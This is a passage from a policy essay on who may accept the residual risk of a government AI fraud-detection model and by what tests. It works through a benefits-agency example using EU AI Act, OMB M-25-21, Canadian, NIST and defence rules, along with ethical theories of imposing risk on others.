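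The group could also fare worse even if caseworkers cleared 80% of false flags overall. If they cleared 90% of everyone else's false flags but only 65% of the group's, 700 honest claimants would still lose their payments, and 490 of them would belong to the group. Its members would then be more than nine times as likely as others to lose a payment.

The results also depend on the agency. If caseworkers at another office cleared only 40% of the same model's false flags, 2,100 honest claimants would lose their payments. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the training it can expect users to have and the setting in which they are likely to use the system. A vendor that sells to both offices would have to make one judgement about residual risks that differ by a factor of three.

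#### A fixed limit

The agency might decide in advance that at most 1% of honest claimants, or 980 people a year, may wrongly lose a payment. The model meets this limit, with 700 people a year wrongly losing a payment, but it would fail if the limit applied to each group separately, because the rate for people born abroad is 1.4%.

A fixed limit is easy for outsiders to check, and it gives staff the clear standard that people applying the Canadian directive wanted. It also fits Article 9's rule that providers set their test thresholds in advance. But it is hard to justify a limit of 1% rather than 0.5%, and an agency that meets the limit has no reason to improve.

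The test result can also depend on luck. If caseworkers cleared 80 of 100 honest claims in the test, their true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so between about 470 and 1,010 honest claimants would lose their payments. The top of that range is over the limit.

#### As low as reasonably practicable

Under this test, wrongly stopping payments to 700 honest claimants is acceptable only if the agency has no reasonable way to reduce that number. The agency could have a second caseworker read every file before a payment stops. If the first caseworker passes on all 1,500 fraud cases along with the 700 mistakes, the second would have 2,200 files to read, which would take about 370 hours at ten minutes each. If the second caseworker caught half of the mistakes, 350 honest claimants would keep their payments, and the agency would spend about one hour of work per claimant helped. An hour of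 work is a small burden compared with six weeks without income, so the agency fails the test until it adds the second reader.

The next safeguard is harder to judge. The agency could protect the other 350 by continuing all payments until an investigator finishes the case. If that takes six weeks, honest claimants would avoid a total of 2,100 weeks without money, but the agency would pay fraudulent claimants for another 9,000 weeks. The test doesn't specify how large a difference is "gross". A week's payment lost from a public budget is also a different kind of harm from a week in which a family can't buy food.

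The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that ignoring costs isn't safer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The standards body later clarified that manufacturers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that they didn't know where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Costs probably still influenced decisions, but in a way that was harder for regulators to see.

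The test also allows a very large risk if reducing it is expensive enough. Teichmann avoids this by adding that nobody should deploy a system whose risk remains unacceptable after state-of-the-art safeguards. But this rule requires an upper limit on risk, which brings back the problem of choosing a number.

#### Benefit against risk

EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A heart implant that sometimes causes infections can be acceptable if it saves many more patients than it harms. Manufacturers therefore don't have to add safeguards that would make a device useless, and even a fairly safe device can be rejected if it does almost nothing for patients.

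The benefits model stops 1,500 frauds and wrongly stops 700 payments. Investigators would find 900 frauds by following tips, so the model adds only 600. An agency that counts all 1,500 as the model's benefit could justify far more harm than the additional 600 warrant.

A more serious problem is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A patient who risks an infection from an implant usually also hopes to benefit from it, but an honest claimant who loses six weeks' income gains almost nothing from the agency's success against fraud. If the model caught twice as many frauds, this test would allow it to harm more honest people, even though none of them would be better off.

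#### No worse than before

M-25-21 requires a comparison with the existing process, which suggests a fourth test, whether the AI system would do less harm than that process. Suppose the old system of tips led to 1,000 wrongly stopped payments a year, and the model would reduce this to 700 while finding more fraud. Refusing the model would then leave more honest people without money, which is a strong argument for approving it.

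Requiring a model only to do better than the process it replaces sets a low standard when that process is bad. If an agency wrongly refused 44% of applicants, a model that wrongly refused 40% would pass. Many agencies have never measured their existing error rate, so they may not know what standard the model has to meet. The kind of mistake can also change, since a harsh investigator affected one district, while a faulty model can affect every district at once.

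#### Choosing between the tests

The model passes some tests and fails others on the same facts. An agency can combine tests. It could set a maximum risk for every group, require reasonable safeguards even when the risk is below that maximum, and refuse any system that does more harm than the process it replaces unless its benefits are large enough to justify the extra harm. As with fairness measures, the agency should choose its tests before it sees the results.

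### Adding up harm to different groups

The comparison with the old system looks worse when the agency separates the two populations. Suppose tips were spread evenly across the population, so people born abroad suffered a fifth of the old system's mistakes.

| Payments wrongly stopped | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Model with human check | 280 | 420 | 700 |

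The total falls by 300, but 80 more people in the group lose their payments. Under a test based on the total, this counts as an improvement because people outside the group gain more than the group loses. Someone in the group could reasonably object that other people's gains don't compensate them for a greater chance of missing the rent.

One argument for judging the model by its total errors is that refusing it would mean 380 more wrongly stopped payments among everyone else, and those claimants miss their rent too. But the agency can try to fix the model before choosing between these outcomes. It could find out which fields produce the gap, or have a second reader check the group's flagged claims before payments are stopped. If the second reader caught half of the mistakes, 140 of the group's members would wrongly lose their payments, fewer than under the old system.

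The agency also shouldn't simply add different kinds of harm together, because a late payment, a leaked medical record and an unjustified investigation have no common unit. To produce a single score, somebody has to decide how many leaked records equal one missed rent payment, and that choice may affect the result more than the measurements do.

### Rare disasters

Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a faulty update could bypass the caseworkers and stop payments to 40,000 honest claimants, and engineers put the chance of this at one in 200 each year. On average, this adds 200 wrongly stopped payments a year to the usual 700. The total of 900 is still below the agency's limit of 980.

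That average covers both the many years when the fault would harm nobody and the bad year when it would leave tens of thousands of people without money at once. Landlords, charities and the agency's phone lines couldn't cope with that many people, so the harm would be more than 40,000 times as bad as one late payment.

The estimate of one in 200 is also almost impossible to check. The agency would have to go about 600 years without the fault to be 95% confident that the annual chance was no higher than that. An official should therefore be wary of accepting the risk of a disaster because somebody has calculated that it is unlikely.

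Limiting the size of a disaster is often easier than estimating its probability. The agency normally stops about nine payments per working day, so it could set the payment system to require a manager's approval for any stops beyond 30 a day. A fault that went unnoticed for a working week could then stop at most 150 payments instead of 40,000. The limit must be outside the software that receives the update, or the same fault could disable the limit.

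If the harm would be irreversible and nobody could limit it, a low estimated probability is a weak reason to approve the system. The official would need good evidence for the estimate and a benefit that no safer system could provide.

### Risks nobody has measured

An official can't judge a risk acceptable without some idea of its size. If nobody has tested the benefits model on claims from disabled people, for example, the chance of a false flag for them might be 1% or 20%, so a signature would only record that the agency went ahead without finding out.

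The agency can often measure the risk by running disabled people's past claims through the model. If it could do this in a few weeks and hasn't, the official should send the assessment back.

Other risks become visible only in live use. No test before launch can show whether caseworkers will still read files carefully after six months, or how fraudsters will respond to the model. If officials always refused systems with unknowns like these, they would refuse nearly every new system, including some that would do less harm than the current process.

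This is the case for provisional approval. The agency could first run the model for three months in one office that handles a tenth of its claims. The model would flag about 125 claims, about 88 of them honest. If the human check failed completely, all 88 claimants would lose their payments, compared with about 18 if it worked as well as in the test. The official can decide whether 88 would be tolerable without knowing how well the check will work. Three months would also provide enough cases to tell a check that clears 80% of honest claims from one that clears half, but not from one that clears 75%.

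Providers may gather this kind of evidence under Article 9, which allows testing in real-world conditions. But provisional approval exposes claimants to risk when they may never have agreed to take part. It can also become permanent by default once staff rely on the system. The approval should therefore end automatically unless the results meet criteria the agency set at the start.

A ceiling of 88 also covers only the harm the agency thought to count. Some people might hear about the new checks and stop applying for benefits they are entitled to, and a count of stopped payments would leave them out. An official can accept an unknown risk only as far as the conditions of approval limit the possible damage. The agency can limit harms nobody has imagined only by keeping the trial small, looking for unexpected effects and being ready to switch the model off.

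### Acceptable, tolerable and lawful

Safety engineers often distinguish acceptable risks from tolerable ones. An acceptable risk is small enough that few people would spend money to reduce it further. People put up with a tolerable risk because they want the benefit, and they expect somebody to keep reducing the risk.

Teichmann applies this distinction to the AI Act as a whole. Banned uses are intolerable, high-risk systems are tolerable if providers keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and minimal-risk systems are broadly acceptable. The benefits model would then be tolerable at best, even though Article 9 uses the word "acceptable". The iTeh Standards preview of the draft standard defines the two terms identically, as a level of risk accepted in context "based on the current values of society". A single definition is simpler, but it loses the useful idea that the agency must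 keep trying to reduce the 700.

A risk can be acceptable or tolerable under any of these tests and still involve breaking the law. Recital 9 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, leaves people's existing rights and remedies under other EU law, including data protection and fundamental rights law, fully in force.

The Act's vocabulary is one possible source of confusion. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes its language of acceptable residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Product safety rules often aim to reduce the rate of harm, but a right belongs to each person, so a claimant who suffers unlawful discrimination has a complaint even if the agency treated the other 97,999 honest claimants perfectly.

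The draft standard separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. Privacy is a qualified right, so an agency may examine claimants' files to prevent fraud if it meets those conditions.

Lawyers should therefore examine the 2.7 ratio before an official decides whether to accept it. EU equality law generally allows a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group only if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If the agency could halve the gap by removing one field from the model and still catch nearly all the fraud, it would struggle to show that the gap was necessary.

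An official can't make an unlawful effect lawful by signing off on it. If a court later finds that a gap between groups is discriminatory, affected claimants can seek a remedy even if the agency followed every step of its approval process. The signed acceptance might then help their case, because it would prove that the agency knew about the gap.

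## Who may sign for residual risk inside an organisation

Lawyers can rule out an unlawful system, but somebody still has to decide whether 700 wrongly stopped payments a year are acceptable from a lawful benefits model. That person could be the head of the fraud unit, the agency's second-in-command or a minister. These people might well decide differently, because the head of the unit knows how rushed the caseworkers are and the minister could hire more.

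### Four allocations of authority

In US security authorisation, the decision belongs to an authorizing official, whom NIST defines as a senior federal official or executive with the authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces the relevant NIST security control, requires this official to authorise the system before it starts operating. The control applies to low-risk systems as well as high-risk ones.

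Under NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), an authorizing official may have a designated representative run the process from day to day, but only the official may make the authorisation decision and sign it.

For AI uses, by contrast, OMB tells agencies in M-25-21 to let trained and accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk. OMB says this delegation is meant to allow swift action "with sufficient guardrails in place". It doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum grade for the person who signs, although it does set one for Chief AI Officers. One unit head could therefore accept the risk of a call-centre voice bot, and another the risk of a system that forecasts crime.

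Since the two processes are separate, the benefits agency might have a senior executive sign for the risk that hackers steal claimants' addresses and a middle manager sign for the risk that claimants lose their income.

Canada ties the approver's rank to the impact level. In the 2023 version of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required no approval to operate a system at Level I or II. A Level III system needed approval from the deputy head, the most senior civil servant in a department, and a Level IV system needed it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme should approve Level I and II systems, with no change to the approvals for Levels III and IV.

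The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability". Under current guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, departments approve their impact assessments as well as review them. The 2024 proposal included this change, so the amended directive probably also includes the proposal's new approvers for Levels I and II.

A small change in the score can therefore change who decides. If one more mitigation point moves the benefits model from Level III to Level II, the decision passes from the deputy head to an assistant deputy minister under the 2024 proposal. Under the 2023 rules, the model would then have needed no approval.

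US defence safety practice also raises the signatory's rank with the risk, but it does so separately for each hazard. Programmes use a standard called MIL-STD-882 to rate how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is, which together give the hazard a risk level. NDIA (2014), the National Defense Industrial Association, published slides quoting the interim acquisition rules of November 2013, which assigned the levels like this:

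- The programme manager, who runs a single programme, accepts medium and low risks.
- An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks.
- The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a whole service or defence agency, accepts high risks.

The programme needs these signatures before it exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces the standard's requirement that a representative of the system's users must also formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If later experience shows that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

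| Rules | Who accepts the risk | What changes the signatory's rank |
|---|---|---|
| US security authorisation | A senior official | Nothing, since every system needs a senior official |
| M-25-21 | A trained official at the lowest appropriate level | The agency's own judgement |
| Canada's directive | Assistant deputy minister (proposed for Levels I and II), deputy head or Treasury Board | The impact level of the whole system |
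| US defence safety | Programme manager, programme executive officer or component acquisition executive | The risk level of each hazard |

Under the defence approach, a less senior official may be able to sign if safeguards reduce the particular danger. For example, the risk of the faulty update stopping payments to 40,000 honest claimants might need the most senior signature. If a separate limit in the payment system capped the damage at 150 payments, a less senior official could reasonably sign. Canada's deduction for safeguards does not depend on whether they reduce the particular danger.

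But the people who estimate a hazard usually work for the programme manager, and a lower estimate keeps the decision with that manager. The standard partly addresses this by requiring formal approval before a programme uses its own definitions of severity or probability, or its own risk matrix. A team therefore can't redefine "serious" without approval, but it can still be optimistic about the probability.

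Rating hazards one by one can also hide their combined risk. A programme manager could accept twenty medium risks on twenty different days, and the ranking alone would never require anyone more senior to review the total.

### Separating the roles

Several people contribute to the decision before anyone signs. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) has separate entries for the authorizing official, the mission owner and the organisation's risk executive, among others. For an AI system in the benefits agency, the main roles might look like this:

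| Role | What the person or group does | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Runs the system and answers for how it works | The head of the fraud unit |
| Assessor | Tests the system and reports the results | A statistician |
| Independent reviewer | Looks for gaps in the assessment | An analyst from another division |
| Governance board | Coordinates AI policy across the agency | Senior managers, lawyers, and privacy and budget staff |
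| Accepting official | Decides whether to go ahead with the remaining risk | The director above the fraud unit |

The most troublesome combination of roles for one person to hold is system owner and accepting official. An owner who has spent a year and most of a budget on the model will find it hard to conclude that the agency shouldn't use it.

OMB doesn't rule out letting an AI system's owner also accept its residual risk, and its preference for someone accountable for the mission outcome may well lead an agency to choose the owner. An agency can avoid this by defining the mission broadly enough. For example, the head of a fraud unit who owns its model is accountable for catching fraud. The director above the unit would be a better choice, because the director doesn't own the model and may be accountable both for catching fraud and for paying honest people on time.

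Canada's proposal for Levels I and II would have the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme complete the assessment, approve it, and then approve the system to operate. Combining these roles may be a sensible way to save effort at Level I. It is harder to defend at Level II, where a system can have moderate effects on people's health or income, although Level II systems must at least have a peer review.

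An owner who also acts as the assessor can choose which tests to run and which results to put on the first page. This is a problem because the owner could decide, for example, that it isn't worth measuring how often the system wrongly flags people born abroad. The owner should still supply facts to the assessor, since nobody else knows the system as well.

If the same person reviews an AI system and accepts its residual risk, nobody else has to answer the review's criticism, and an official who wants to approve the system can write a mild review.

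Reporting lines can defeat the separation even when the names on the form are different. An analyst in the fraud unit who never worked on the model would meet OMB's test of independence, even if the unit's head writes that analyst's performance review. An agency could fix this by choosing reviewers from another division and having someone outside the project assign them. A very small agency with no other division could supplement its own reviewer with one borrowed from outside the agency.

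M-25-21 requires each large agency to have a governance board chaired by an official at the level of deputy secretary, normally the second most senior person in a department. Its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights, among other subjects. The board is well placed to notice when two divisions are buying the same flawed product. But OMB doesn't require it to approve individual systems, and the impact assessment needs a signature from "the individual accepting the risk". The board can advise that individual or refuse to fund the project, but its vote doesn't replace the signature.

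### The case for signing at a low level

The head of the fraud unit knows details that a summary tends to omit, such as which office is short of staff and how long it takes to restart a stopped payment. If the assessment assumes ten minutes per file, the head of the unit can tell whether anyone will have that long, whereas a deputy secretary would have to take the figure on trust.

Senior officials also have little time. If the deputy secretary of Veterans Affairs spent three hours reviewing each of the department's 215 high-impact uses, the reviews would take 645 hours, or about sixteen full working weeks. In practice, the deputy secretary would either skim the files or leave them waiting.

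Delaying approval can also harm people. If the model would cut wrongly stopped payments from 1,000 a year to 700, then for each month spent waiting for a senior signature, another 25 honest claimants lose their payments. The approval file does not mention these claimants, so approvers can easily treat delay as the cautious choice.

A single official close to the work can be clearly responsible for it. When a form passes through six levels of management, each signatory can assume that somebody below has checked the evidence and somebody above will catch any mistake. The most senior person then signs last, and may know the least about the system.

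### The case for sending the decision higher

The people closest to a system often gain the most from approving it. The frauds the model catches count towards the fraud unit's targets, while the 700 wrongly stopped payments may appear only in the complaints office's figures. Training won't remove that incentive, because an official can understand the harm and still give it too little weight. An official who answers for both sets of figures has more reason to care about both.

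But senior officials have their own incentives. A deputy secretary who has publicly promised large savings from AI may be under more pressure than the head of the fraud unit to approve the model. Sending a decision higher changes the conflict of interest and sometimes makes it worse.

The National Bureau of Standards made a stronger argument in 1983, based on what the signer has the power to do. If the head of the fraud unit can't hire a second reader for the files, they can in practice only accept 700 mistakes or abandon the model. A more senior official can pay for the second reader.

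The approver must also be able to stop the project. An official who can formally refuse to sign, but whose superior has already announced the launch date, isn't really deciding whether to launch.

These arguments suggest reading OMB's "lowest appropriate level" as the level of the lowest-ranking official who understands the evidence, can pay for a reasonable repair, can stop the system, and answers for the harm as well as the benefit. That official may be a team leader for a tool that sorts office mail, and is probably the director above the fraud unit for the benefits model.

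Disagreement is another good reason to send a decision higher. M-25-21 doesn't require this, so an official may read a reviewer's serious objection and sign anyway. An agency could add a rule that an unresolved objection goes up one level. If reviewers had unresolved objections to a tenth of the uses at Veterans Affairs, spending three hours on each would take even the deputy secretary only about 65 hours a year. But the rule might put reviewers under pressure to call their objections minor.

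### Forty small risks

Some risks are visible only to someone who looks at all of an organisation's systems together. Suppose an agency runs 40 AI systems that fail independently, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. An official responsible for one system could expect to wait about 50 years for a serious failure, and might reasonably accept that risk.

The chance that a given system gets through the year is 98%, so the chance that all 40 do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%. The agency's chance of at least one serious failure is therefore:

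*1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%*

Over five years, the agency's chance of a serious failure rises to about 98%, even if each of the forty officials makes a defensible decision.

If the agency's leaders wanted to keep the yearly chance of any serious failure to 10%, each system's risk would have to be about 0.26%, nearly eight times lower. No official could work that out without knowing how many other systems there were.

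The assumption that the systems fail independently matters a great deal. If all 40 run on the same supplier's model, one bad update might break them all. If they only ever fail together, the chance of any failure in a year is 2%, but that failure hits all 40 services. The average number of failures is 0.8 a year whether the systems fail independently or together. An agency can usually cope with one broken service by moving staff from the others, but it can't do that when every service breaks at once.

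A high total risk isn't a reason to refuse all the systems, either. If each of the 40 older processes they replace had a 3% yearly chance of an equally serious failure, the agency's yearly chance of at least one would have been about 70%. Approving the AI systems would then have reduced it to 55%.

The calculation is a reason for someone senior to see the total, but not for that person to sign for every system. The deputy secretary could set a limit for the whole agency and let lower officials accept risks within it. Any system that would push the agency over the limit, or that shares a critical supplier with many others, would go to a more senior official.

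Federal agencies have part of what they would need to assess their combined risk. OMB has Chief AI Officers keep a central record of high-impact uses, and senior managers can discuss them at the board. But M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to combine the residual risks or look for shared points of failure. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments send it a summary for each system before launch, signed by the responsible assistant deputy minister, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. Those summaries would show whether each system complied with the directive, but a government with 40 compliant systems can still face the 55% risk.

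Adding up the risks would require estimates that most agencies don't have. Few could say whether a system's yearly chance of serious failure is 2% or 0.5%. Across 40 systems, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure a year would be 55% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower. A list of which systems depend on which suppliers would be easier to compile and probably more useful than a precise-looking total.

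### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

Chief AI Officers are well placed to see all of an agency's AI systems, but they also have a stake in how many it uses. Under M-25-21, they promote the adoption of AI, advise the agency's head and guide investment. They also oversee compliance with the risk rules, set up the process for independent review, and track decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact. They can waive required safeguards. GovEvents' *New AI Guidance, Similar Goals*, a trade blog post, quotes a description of the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

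If the agency's leaders judge the Chief AI Officer by the number of systems launched, the officer has a conflict of interest, because strict reviewers make a good performance rating harder to get. The officer could design a review process with short deadlines and agreeable reviewers without ever interfering in a particular review.

Researchers at Stanford University found that 89% of publicly named Chief AI Officers held another post. OMB allows agencies to choose an existing official with significant expertise in AI, such as the chief information officer or chief data officer. If the chief information officer whose staff built the benefits model also became Chief AI Officer, that person would be promoting AI, overseeing compliance and supervising the model's developers at the same time.

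The 89% doesn't measure how often this happens, because some second posts may have little to do with the systems under review. Still, it shows that a separate, full-time Chief AI Officer was the exception.

There are respectable reasons for combining promotion and oversight:

- **Early access.** Project teams invite someone who can help them. An official whose only power is to refuse may not hear about the benefits model until the contract is signed, when changes are expensive.
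- **Balanced incentives.** An official who is blamed for every failure and gets no credit for any success has a reason to refuse useful systems. Those refusals have victims too, such as the honest claimants who keep losing payments under the old system.
- **Scarce expertise.** People who understand both AI and government are hard to hire. A small agency may have only one.
- **Existing authority.** A chief information officer already has a budget, a staff and a seat at senior meetings, which a newly hired official might lack for years.

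These reasons support giving one person both jobs more than they support giving that person the final word on both. Early access, for example, requires the Chief AI Officer to help project teams, but someone else can choose the reviewers, such as the deputy secretary who chairs the board or the agency's general counsel.

M-25-21 already limits the damage in one respect, because it doesn't make the Chief AI Officer the default accepting official. A programme official can sign for the benefits model, while the Chief AI Officer advises and checks the decision. That check disappears if an agency has the Chief AI Officer sign as well. It is also weak when the Chief AI Officer's own staff built the system, in which case someone else should oversee it.

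The board can't fully make up for these weaknesses while the Chief AI Officer is its vice-chair and probably supplies most of its information. The deputy secretary should at least hear directly from reviewers whose objections the accepting official has overruled.

### A supplier's model that nobody can inspect

If an agency buys a benefits model and the supplier refuses to show anyone the code or training data, the agency can still test the system from outside, but somebody has to sign for the remaining risk without knowing how the model works.

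The supplier can't accept residual risk on the agency's behalf. It can vouch for its product and promise compensation, but it has no authority to decide what risk the public should bear. An agency official must decide whether to accept the risk of this particular use, based on the available evidence.

The decision should go to somebody who can renegotiate or cancel the contract, because the contract is the reason the evidence is missing. The head of the fraud unit may understand the test results as well as anyone, but probably can't change the contract. Someone without that power could only note the lack of access in the file and sign.

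In the 2023 version of Canada's directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments that use proprietary systems to keep the right to access and test them, and to let outside parties review them. The right applies when access is necessary for a specific purpose, such as an audit, investigation or court case. This is useful after something has gone wrong, but an official who wants to examine the system before signing may need a broader clause.

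Updates can also make an acceptance of risk out of date. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the official who signed in January has accepted the risk of a system that is no longer in use. According to slides that NDIA published in 2012, the defence rules treat an acceptance as valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. A civilian agency could adopt that rule if its contract requires the supplier to announce changes. If the supplier won't agree to that, no official of any rank can accept the risk for more than a short time.

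### A system that two agencies share

Suppose a pensions agency wants to run its own claims through the benefits agency's model. The benefits agency's official is poorly placed to sign for both agencies, even though a single signature would be convenient. The official has no authority over the pensions caseworkers and may know nothing about pensioners, who might be slower to answer letters or less likely to have online accounts.

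Agencies could divide sign-off as they do in security authorisation, where they often share "common controls", such as a data centre's locks or a login service. Under the requirement reproduced by CSF Tools, one official authorises the shared controls, and the official responsible for each system that relies on them must accept their use. Similarly, the benefits official could sign for the model and the servers, while the pensions official signs for using the model on pensioners. This arrangement fits M-25-21 because risk acceptance there applies to an AI use, and the two agencies have different uses.

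Even when two officials have signed, both may miss a risk that arises later. For example, the benefits agency might retrain the model to catch a new kind of fraud. The agency's own results improve, but the new version wrongly flags twice as many pensioners. The benefits official sees no problem, and the pensions official doesn't know that the model has changed.

NIST's definition of the authorizing official covers risk to "other organizations, and the Nation", so the benefits official would have to consider security and privacy risks to the pensions agency. M-25-21 doesn't explicitly give the same duty to the person who accepts AI risk. The agencies should therefore agree in writing who must announce changes, who tests them on pensioners' claims, and who can switch the model off. The pensions agency also needs a way to process claims without the model, because otherwise its official can't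 realistically withdraw approval.

Sending the decision higher doesn't help much here. The lowest-ranking official with authority over two separate federal departments may be the president.

### An official who doesn't understand the evidence

A director signs after receiving a two-page summary that correctly gives the benefits model's accuracy as 96%. Of 100,000 claims, the model flags 1,500 fraudulent ones and leaves 94,500 honest ones alone, so it is right about 96,000.

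A model that never flagged anyone would be useless but 98% accurate, because 98,000 of the 100,000 claims are honest. The director has approved the system based on a lower accuracy figure than that, and may not know that 70% of its flags are wrong.

M-25-21 requires a signature from the person accepting the risk, and this signature meets that bare requirement. OMB also says that these officials should be trained, but doesn't specify in what. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page gives accountability as the purpose of having a senior official determine whether a risk is acceptable. A director who signed without understanding the evidence can and should still be held to account, because excusing ignorance would give officials a good reason not to read the file. But if the assessors knew that the 96% figure was misleading and left out the other figures, they share the blame.

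It is better to find out whether the director understands the remaining risk before they sign, because accountability afterwards does little for claimants who have already missed their rent. The reviewer could ask how many honest people are likely to lose a payment each year, which group is most at risk, and what result would make the director withdraw the approval. The director doesn't need to know how the model was trained, but should postpone the decision if they can't answer these questions. This check takes perhaps half an hour and also tests the summary of the evidence. If several capable officials give the wrong answers, the assessors have probably explained the evidence badly.

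This kind of failure becomes more likely as decisions move up, because each level tends to shorten the document for the next. When a decision goes to someone more senior, the reviewer's comments and the main figures should go with it unedited, and the reviewer should be present when it is made.

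## Accepting risk on behalf of people outside the organisation

The director who signs for the benefits model accepts a risk that falls on other people. If the model goes wrong, honest claimants might miss a rent payment, though they have no part in approving it. Similarly, patients bear the risk when a hospital manager approves a diagnostic tool, and people who rely on a power grid bear it when a company releases a model that strangers could use to attack the grid.

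People who accept a risk usually face it themselves. A climber, for example, decides to climb, enjoys the view and may break a leg. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) distinguishes the people who face a risk from those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. At the benefits agency, the director makes the decision and benefits from better fraud figures, while honest claimants face the risk with almost no benefit and no say in the decision.

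### The argument from consent

On one view the director's signature can't make this right, because nobody may accept a risk for somebody else without asking. For the benefits model, the argument runs like this:

1. Every honest claimant has a right not to lose a payment through the agency's mistake.
2. Anyone with a right not to suffer a harm also has a right that others don't expose them to a risk of it.
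3. Only the person who holds a right can waive it, by consenting.
4. The claimants haven't consented to the model.
5. So the agency violates the rights of all 98,000 honest claimants when it switches the model on.

The conclusion is sweeping, since it covers the 97,300 honest claimants who will never lose a payment as well as the 700 who will.

Adding a consent box to the claim form would do little to get around the fourth premise, because someone who needs the money for food can't freely refuse. And if claimants could opt out of the model without penalty, fraudsters would be the first to do so.

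Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which has some merit. Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is below. Most people would blame the thrower even if the brick hit nobody.

The problem with the premise is that it has no lower limit on the probability of harm. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small that probability could be and still violate someone's rights. He doubted that any cut-off would be credible, because in the same moral tradition even stealing a penny is a violation. If there is no minimum for the harm, it is hard to see why there should be one for the probability.

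### Decisions nobody could approve one by one

A city council that lets buses use a street slightly raises the chance that a bus will hit somebody who lives there. It also exposes residents to some risk when it sets a speed limit or decides which roads to grit first. If the council needed every resident's consent, any resident could stop the buses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about driving, arguing that a universal veto would produce "a society of stalemates".

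Even if each of the 98,000 honest claimants independently had a 99.99% chance of agreeing to the model, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about one in 18,000.

Keeping the old system also exposes claimants to risk without their consent, since it wrongly stopped 1,000 payments a year. If the lack of consent rules out the model, it rules out the old system too, so an official can't choose between them on that basis.

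The argument therefore doesn't support a ban, but the encyclopedia entry suggests that people still have a right not to face risks that others create, which good enough reasons can override. If so, the agency owes the claimants a justification, even though it doesn't need their permission. Philosophers haven't agreed on what justification would be sufficient. Steigleder wrote in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to determine which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, were still only sketches.

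### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's answer begins with reciprocity. One driver may slightly endanger another because the other may do the same in return. Modern life involves exchanging many different risks and benefits, so Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends the idea to let one person expose another to a risk if both belong to a fair system of sharing risks that makes the exposed person better off.

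The person who faces the risk has to benefit, and an average gain isn't enough. This matters for claimants born abroad, who receive a disproportionate share of the model's false flags.

| Yearly chance that an honest claimant wrongly loses a payment | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Model with one caseworker's check | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Model with a second reader for the group's files | 0.7% | 0.5% |

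With only one caseworker checking, the model makes most claimants safer but the group less safe, so it doesn't work to the group's advantage. When the second reader checks too, everyone is safer than before, and the model has a good chance of passing Hansson's test.

However, it is unclear what counts as part of the "system". A director could argue that people born abroad also use the hospitals and roads that the recovered money helps to fund, but almost any risk would pass if such benefits counted. If the system is only the fraud check, almost no risk would pass, because an honest claimant gains nothing from being checked. An official would do best to count only benefits from the programme that creates the risk, since those are the ones the agency can measure.

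An approval gate based on this reply would need figures for each group and compensation where the exchange is uneven. The agency could cover late fees and interest as well as the missing payments. If that money came from the fraud unit's budget, the unit would also have a reason to care about the 700 mistakes. Compensation would do much less for a claimant who had already lost their home.

### Justifying the risk to each person

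Contractualism is a family of moral theories that judge a rule by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a thousand taxpayers who each save a few pence can't add up their savings to outweigh one eviction.

Risk creates a problem for this approach because a person's complaint may look very different before and after the harm occurs. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma. If complaints depend on what happens ("ex post"), the evicted claimant has a stronger complaint than any taxpayer, and the agency can't use the model. Most public policies would also be hard to justify, because they leave somebody badly off. If complaints depend only on what each person could expect beforehand ("ex ante"),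 many more policies can be justified, but it becomes unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Even the ex ante version can favour either system, depending on how claims are weighed. Compared with the old system, the benefits model with one check raises the group's risk by 0.41 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 0.48. The model is narrowly preferable if the person with the most to gain or lose has the strongest claim. But if the overall risk to the worst-placed person matters most, the old system is preferable, because nobody under it faces a risk above 1.0%. Once the second reader is added to the model, no claimant would have reason to prefer the old system.

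In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. A claimant who never loses a payment may still put off buying a winter coat in case the money stops. On this view, that claimant also has a complaint, though a smaller one than someone who lost a payment and missed the rent.

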